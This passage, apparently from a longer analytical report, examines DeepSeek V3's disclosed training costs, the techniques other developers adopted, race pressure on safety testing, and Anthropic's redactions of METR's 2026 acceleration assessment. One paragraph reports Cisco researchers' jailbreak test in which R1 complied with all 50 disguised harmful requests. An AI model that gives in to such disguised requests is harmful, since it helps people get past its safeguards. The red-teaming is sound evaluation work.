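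Amodei used other Cold War terms for the two outcomes he foresaw, a "bipolar" world if China got millions of chips and a "unipolar" one if it did not. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that he had left out other possibilities, such as agreeing not to turn the technology into weapons. It pointed out that American companies were already selling AI to the military, with OpenAI working with the defence company Anduril. Amodei wrote that he wanted China to share in AI's medical and scientific benefits and that he aimed to prevent military dominance. He wrote less about how the Chinese government might react to a policy designed to keep it behind.

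### Would a closer race mean less safety testing?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who chaired an international scientific report on its risks, raised this worry in the Guardian on 29 January 2025. He said a developer that believes it is far ahead has time to be careful, but one that thinks a rival is level with it will feel pressure to speed up and may give safety less attention.

If testing a new model properly takes three months, a company with a ten-month lead can do the tests and still release its model seven months ahead. A company with a two-month lead would end up a month behind. Bengio's argument therefore depends on how close the competitors are in ability. Cost also matters to it, because cheaper training lets more companies compete, including some with no safety staff. The $5.6 million figure made that effect look larger than it was because it covered only the final training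 run.

Julia Stoyanovich, director of the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, told a House science subcommittee that a "Cold War" over AI would benefit nobody, because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. She saw rivals' ability to catch up cheaply as a reason to doubt that anyone could win.

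Paul Kassianik and Amin Karbasi of Cisco, the network equipment company, suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods might have made R1 less safe. They gave the model 50 harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and it complied with all of them. Their comparison with other models makes the explanation doubtful. Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU hours to train as V3, failed 96% of the tests, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26%. The effort a developer puts into safeguards probably matters more than what it spends on training.

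There is little evidence that DeepSeek changed American developers' behaviour. The strongest is a post by Sam Altman on 27 January, in which he praised what R1 delivered for the price and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but that was on schedule. Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would follow in about two weeks.

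It is just as hard to tell from OpenAI's prices whether it was responding to DeepSeek. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini. That was 63% less than it had charged for o1-mini in September and about twice the price of R1. According to Lehane's submission, the price of a given level of AI normally falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the price would have fallen by about 58% in the four and a half months between the two models, so little of the cut can be attributed to DeepSeek. OpenAI's decision to include o3-mini in the free version of ChatGPT looks more like a response, because Altman announced it three days after R1's release. In China, Baidu reacted more clearly, saying in February that it would make its chatbot free.

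The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, down from months for earlier ones. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure, and OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Bengio had feared changes of this kind. Neither can be attributed to DeepSeek, because OpenAI was also racing Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and would have been without V3.

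### Could the United States have kept its lead?

Unlike Amodei, some investors concluded that no policy could have preserved a large American lead. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), from Andreessen's firm a16z, called secrecy "a delusion" because so many Chinese nationals work at Google and OpenAI, and argued that closed models had handed influence to China. Leaks are a poor explanation of V3, since nobody has shown that its main techniques leaked from an American company. The firm also invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from free models. A better reason to doubt secrecy is that several Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders since V3, whatever mix of their own research, imported chips and copying they relied on.

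Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that there had been a "massive overreaction" to DeepSeek, Reinicke reported. Google competes with DeepSeek, but Hassabis had already called the hype exaggerated in February 2025, so his view was more than hindsight. He was right that the fear of a collapse in chip sales was overblown, but the fear of Chinese competition has proved better founded. Hassabis also told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for that year.

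## What came of publishing the details, and would withholding them have been better?

Other developers adopted several of the techniques DeepSeek published, and they could have done so without knowing what V3 cost to train. The published GPU hours let outsiders check how efficient DeepSeek had been. Keeping the hours secret would probably have prevented some of the confusion of January 2025. But analysts could still have worked out that the run cost between $2 million and $20 million, and R1's ability and low price would still have been news. Keeping the techniques secret would have slowed competitors more, though DeepSeek had published two of the most important ones before V3 came out.

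### How three of the techniques work

A language model uses every earlier token to generate the next one. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value carries the token's information. A standard model stores separate keys and values for each of its attention heads, which process different relationships in the text. In a long conversation, the stored keys and values fill much of a chip's memory and limit how many people the chip can serve.

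Multi-head latent attention stores one short list per token and rebuilds the rest when the model needs it:

c = W₁ × h

keys = W₂ × c, values = W₃ × c

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, c is the short list, and the three Ws are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. V3 has 128 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, so a standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 512 for c and 64 for the token's position, a total of 576, or about one fifty-seventh as many.

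The second technique is to use many small experts. Suppose a layer has 64 large experts and sends each token to two of them. Splitting each expert into four gives 256 small ones, as in V3, and sending each token to eight of them takes the same amount of computation. But the number of possible combinations rises from 2,016 to about 400 trillion, which lets experts specialise more narrowly.

Some experts tend to receive more tokens than others, so the chips that hold them fall behind while other chips sit idle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a simple correction. Each expert has a bias, a small number that the program adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, the program slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. If a popular expert scores 0.60 with a bias of −0.05, and another scores 0.57 with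 a bias of +0.01, the program compares 0.55 with 0.58 and picks the second. The bias affects only this choice, and the program uses the original scores to weight the chosen experts' outputs.

Training with 8-bit numbers saves memory and time, but eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so programs have to rescale numbers to fit. If one scale covers a large table, a single huge entry can make many small ones round to zero. DeepSeek divided its tables into blocks, for example of 128 by 128 numbers, and gave each block its own scale, so that an extreme number reduces precision only in its own block.

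### Which later models adopted them

The clearest case of another company adopting V3's published design is Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025. It has about a trillion parameters and uses multi-head latent attention and 384 small experts, with eight active for each token. *Kimi K2.5*, a set of technical notes on its successor, calls the design "DeepSeek-V3-like". The successor has 61 layers, as V3 does, and one expert that is always active. Moonshot also made changes, such as using 64 attention heads instead of V3's 128.

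Of V3's design choices, small experts spread furthest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, places V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in the same main line of design, although they differ in how they balance load across experts and in whether one expert is always active. According to the survey, the most common design in 2026 includes small experts and the overlap of communication with computation, both of which V3 used. It lists balancing by bias as one of two usual options.

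Developers adopted the parts of DeepSeek's design that suited them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models separate from Moonshot's. Its two mixture-of-experts models follow DeepSeek's pattern of using small experts and always-active experts, but the whole family saves memory in attention with an older method, in which groups of heads share keys and values. The *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* compare a component of Moonshot's 2026 model to multi-head latent attention because it compresses large layers in a similar way. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses the same component. The resemblance may show DeepSeek's influence, but compressing large tables of numbers is an old idea, and a developer's own statement would be stronger evidence.

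DeepSeek has since replaced one of the three techniques, V3's attention design, but kept the small experts, the balancing by bias and the 8-bit training software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on the models it released that April, describes a new attention design that also merges neighbouring tokens, four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 10% as much memory for earlier tokens as V3.2, an update of V3. A competitor that copied V3's attention design in December 2024 was using a method that DeepSeek abandoned 16 months later.

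DeepSeek also used methods that others had published. It trained most of V4 with Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that Moonshot had already used for Kimi K2. It also capped extreme values to make training more stable, a technique it credits to OpenAI. V4 had sudden jumps in its training loss, which V3 had largely avoided. DeepSeek describes two remedies in its report and acknowledges that it does not fully understand why they work.

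None of this borrowing depended on the $5.576 million figure. To copy a technique, a developer needs its equations and settings, and DeepSeek's cost table contains neither. The GPU hours may have helped by showing engineers that the techniques worked together cheaply at full scale and were worth copying.

The evidence of adoption is also biased, because it covers only developers who publish their designs. Amodei expected American companies to use any of DeepSeek's methods they didn't already have, but the public can't tell whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google did so in their closed models. Some of the methods also predate V3. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that DeepSeek had already tested multi-head latent attention and its small experts in DeepSeek-V2, whose design it had published earlier in 2024.

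### What developers have disclosed since

Several developers have published training costs since V3, but usually with less of the information needed to check them.

| Model | Computation or cost | Training text | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.788 million GPU hours | 14.8 trillion tokens | H800 |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | $534,700 for reinforcement learning only | Not applicable to this stage | H800 |
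| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 2.1 million GPU hours | "Trillions" of tokens | H100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 | 147,000 GPU hours on top of V3 | Not applicable to this stage | H800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | No figure with the training setup | 33 trillion tokens | Not named there |

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, a figure that would have been useful in January 2025. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed, those hours cost $4.2 million, less than V3's. So an American company had also trained a capable model for a few million dollars of chip time, but its figure attracted far less attention than DeepSeek's. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation they made for V3, because it requires the number of training tokens as well as the hours and active parameters, and OpenAI did not disclose the number of tokens.

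Like R1's, MiniMax's figure leaves out the cost of the base model. It covers about three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, at a rental price of about $2.07 per chip per hour.

DeepSeek's own disclosure changed the most. The V3 paper's introduction has a cost table on its second page, but the V4 paper's introduction has none, and the paper's account of pre-training gives neither GPU hours nor the size of the cluster. The V4 paper gives many other details, including the learning rates, the number of experts in each layer, the maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens and the order in which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts. It mentions Nvidia and Huawei chips, but only as hardware on which DeepSeek tested a piece of communication software.

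An outsider can still estimate much of what is missing. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, so the rule of thumb from the earlier check of V3 gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times the computation for V3's pre-training. It would take 7.9 million GPU hours on H800s running as efficiently as V3's did, or $15.7 million at $2 an hour. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of V3's total. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most measures. These estimates omit part of the attention calculation, which matters more for V4 because it was trained on texts of up to a million tokens.

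They also omit post-training, which accounted for only 5,000 of V3's GPU hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then had one model learn from more than ten of them. DeepSeek's description doesn't include enough numbers to estimate the cost of this stage, which could be a substantial part of the total.

According to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 and lost time moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If V4 had come with a cost table like V3's, which covered only the final training run, the table would also have left out that failed run.

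DeepSeek didn't say which type of chip it used to train V4, so others had to guess. ChinaTalk concluded in April that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia hardware and described the company as "stuck using old Hoppers". In November, Will DePue's analysis matched V4 to the newer Blackwell chips. DeepSeek may have had legal reasons to leave out the chip type, since naming a Blackwell chip would have invited questions about how it got access to one. It may also have decided that another cost figure would do it more harm than good. DeepSeek stopped publishing the figures that help others judge its claims, although it kept publishing techniques that help its competitors.

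### What the GPU hours were good for

The best argument for publishing the GPU hours is that it let others check DeepSeek's claim. V3's pre-training would take at least 0.46 million GPU hours on H800s, even if they ran nonstop at full 8-bit speed, so anyone could have refuted a claim of 0.3 million. A false claim of 1.5 million would have been harder to catch, because chips running unusually well could have achieved it.

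A published figure also lets people correct their idea of the trend. Without DeepSeek's number, Amodei could hardly have argued that V3's cost was on trend, and nobody could have tested his argument. People who design limits on computing power also need such figures, because a limit on cluster size makes sense only if they know roughly how many chips it takes to train a strong model. V3's 2,048 chips is one of the few public figures they have.

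The published GPU hours were less useful for judging how close DeepSeek was to the American leaders, because people could test the model itself. DeepSeek's V4 report estimates that V4 is three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt wider. Neither judgement depends on a training cost, but the cost helps show how many others could follow. If a strong model takes 2,000 chips for two months, dozens of companies and governments can afford the final run.

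Governments are now deciding whether to pay for an existing model or train their own. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out how they might choose in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, drawing on work on public models in Singapore and Switzerland. They warn that training from scratch can be prohibitively expensive, and note that governments often keep the details of contracts with AI companies secret. Published training figures make up for some of that missing information. The Swiss model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as V3's, though V3 has almost ten times as many parameters. That comparison gives a government planning its own model a reason to consider V3's design.

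A ministry could also read in a newspaper that DeepSeek had "developed" its model for $5.6 million and budget the same amount for its own. It would then run out of money long before it had bought the chips, hired the staff and paid for the experiments.

### What publishing cost

The objection to publishing techniques is that every developer gets them, including unscrupulous ones and those with the most chips. How serious this is depends on how much time a technique saves, which can be calculated with the same formula as the delay from export controls. At Amodei's rate of 4x a year, a 1.2x improvement saves about a month and a half, a 2x improvement six months, and a 10x improvement about twenty months. These are upper limits, because a competitor gains only the time it would otherwise have needed to find the technique itself, and Amodei's rate already includes some techniques that companies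 learned from one another.

For people who worry that competition leaves too little time for safety testing, even a few months may matter. But independent researchers can study a design only if they know its details, and many of them work at universities that could never have developed it. Lu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for governments, in which openness lets outsiders audit a model and can build trust, but also makes misuse easier and gives away any advantage the developer had.

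Withholding the paper would have kept only part of DeepSeek's work secret. Anyone who runs V3 on their own machines needs software that carries out the compressed attention and uses the biases to route tokens to experts, so releasing the parameters would have made those parts of the design public even without a paper. DeepSeek could still have hidden how it trained the model: the rule for adjusting the biases, the handling of 8-bit numbers, the DualPipe schedule and the custom communication code. The schedule and communication code mostly made up for the H800's slow links, so they were less useful to American companies with unrestricted chips. By publishing its block-by-block 8-bit training method, however, DeepSeek gave away something valuable to anyone with recent hardware.

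The objection to publishing the cost is that people can easily misread a number quoted without context. This problem is separate from the spread of techniques. Rivals could use almost nothing in V3's cost table, but newspapers could easily quote it without the sentence about what it excluded. The pages on 8-bit arithmetic were valuable to rivals and unlikely to be misquoted in the press. A developer worried about helping its competitors should therefore hold back the methods first, while one worried about alarm should look first at how it presents the cost. Leaving out the dollar figure would hardly have helped, since anyone who knew the rental price of a chip could have calculated it from the chip-hours.

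### When only one side publishes

Many of the misreadings arose because DeepSeek had published a cost and its main American competitors had not, so readers supplied their own figures for the competitors. V3 looked 4 times cheaper if they used Amodei's hint about Sonnet, 11 times cheaper with Meta's GPU hours, 30 times cheaper with an outside estimate for Llama, and several hundred times cheaper with a company's total spending. Only the 11-fold figure came from two published measurements of the same kind.

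DeepSeek's competitors could not answer properly without giving up secrets of their own. Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's" for Sonnet was too vague to show whether V3 was ahead of the trend or behind it. One more digit would have settled more of the argument than the rest of his essay did. Rivals could also have used it to judge how far their own methods lagged, but they would not have learned from it how Anthropic trained the model.

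This imbalance is likely to recur because it serves companies' interests. A low training cost is good advertising, especially for a newcomer that wants to show what it can do with few chips, while a high cost may worry investors. If companies mostly publish low costs, the public sees a selection of unusually cheap runs and may think that all training is getting cheaper faster than it is. OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss fits this pattern too, as the company has not published GPU hours for its flagship models.

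### If DeepSeek had left out the GPU hours

Suppose DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 with the same parameters and the same prices, but no account of the training run. Analysts would have known from the files that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. They would have had to guess three other things, and reasonable ranges in early 2025 might have been these:

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
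| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Chip speed, as a share of the 16-bit maximum | 45% | 20% |
| GPU hours that follow | 1.4 million | 6.2 million |
| Rent per hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the final run | $2.1 million | $18.7 million |

The true answer is inside the range of $2 million to $19 million, and even $19 million is far below the Stanford AI Index's estimates for American models. A competent analyst could therefore have told investors that V3 had probably been cheap to train. Few people would have believed the analyst as readily as the company, and a headline with the range would have spread less widely than one with "$6 million", though it might have made clearer to readers that the number was an estimate.

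Outsiders could have used the price to judge what it cost to run the model. Producing one token takes about two FLOP for each active parameter, or 74 billion in total. If a chip runs at a tenth of its maximum 16-bit speed while generating text, it produces about 4.8 million tokens an hour. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost about 42 cents. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, so it could plausibly have done so without a subsidy, though the assumption about speed is rough. But outsiders could not have worked out the training cost from the price, because a company sets its prices by what competitors charge and what the service costs to run, and it has already spent the money for training.

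Other facts would have remained unknown. Nobody can tell from a finished model whether its developer used 2,048 chips for two months or 20,000 for six days, and DePue's method of identifying the type of chip was still almost two years away. Withholding the details would have hurt the debate over export controls most, because that debate depended on which chips DeepSeek had and how many it needed. If DeepSeek had not described its cluster, the most prominent number might well have been the unconfirmed 50,000 Hopper chips, and coverage in January 2025 could have focused on smuggling instead of how little DeepSeek had spent.

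Which reactions would have come anyway? The answers here are judgements, since nobody can rerun that month.

| Reaction | Likely course without the GPU hours |
|---|---|
| The rush to try R1 and DeepSeek's app | The same |
| Bans on government devices | The same, as they concerned data |
| Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" | The same, as it concerned ability |
| Trump's praise for a cheaper method | Similar, with R1's price as the evidence |
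| The fall in chip and power shares | Probably smaller or slower |
| The $6 million headlines | Fewer, with a wider spread of numbers |
| The argument that V3's cost was on trend | Much weaker |

The effect on share prices is the hardest to judge. The GPU hours gave investors a number to repeat, but R1's low price also suggested that AI could work with far less computing, and that might have been enough to start a sell-off. The loss of $590 billion in a single day seems less likely without the cost figure, but a serious fall was still possible.

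Thompson could check the cost claim on the day of the crash because DeepSeek had published the details he needed. Withholding the GPU hours would have removed only some of the causes of the alarm, as well as the best means of answering it.

### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

A later case shows how withholding works in practice. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's staff interviewed employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each. They concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of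 the speedup.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is also the argument against publishing efficiency details, such as how much computation training takes and what reduces it. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important kinds of evidence it was not free to discuss.

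This arrangement avoids one weakness of DeepSeek's disclosure, because someone outside the company saw the internal figures before the public heard the conclusion. No outside evaluator checked DeepSeek's figure, so readers had to rely on arithmetic. If an evaluator had examined Sonnet's training cost in 2024, Amodei could have pointed to a confirmed number, or at least a range, without revealing any methods.

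The disadvantage is that people must trust the evaluator's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. METR cautioned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Thompson, Epoch AI and Press could each make their own calculations about V3's training and compare results, but outsiders cannot do this with Anthropic's data.

Withholding details does not prevent misleading impressions either. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators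 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Like DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure, the public statement was accurate but left readers with the wrong idea. DeepSeek published its qualification in the next sentence, while Anthropic's was in a document that only an invited evaluator could read.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised to act if its models crossed a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

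Redaction did little to keep people calm. "Twice as fast" is as easy to repeat as "$6 million", and Mowshowitz wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them because he preferred a redacted report to none. Outsiders cannot tell how far Anthropic was trying to avoid a faster race and how far it was protecting a commercial lead, since the same redactions serve both purposes. Mowshowitz backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which could let legislators read the evidence without giving it to other developers.
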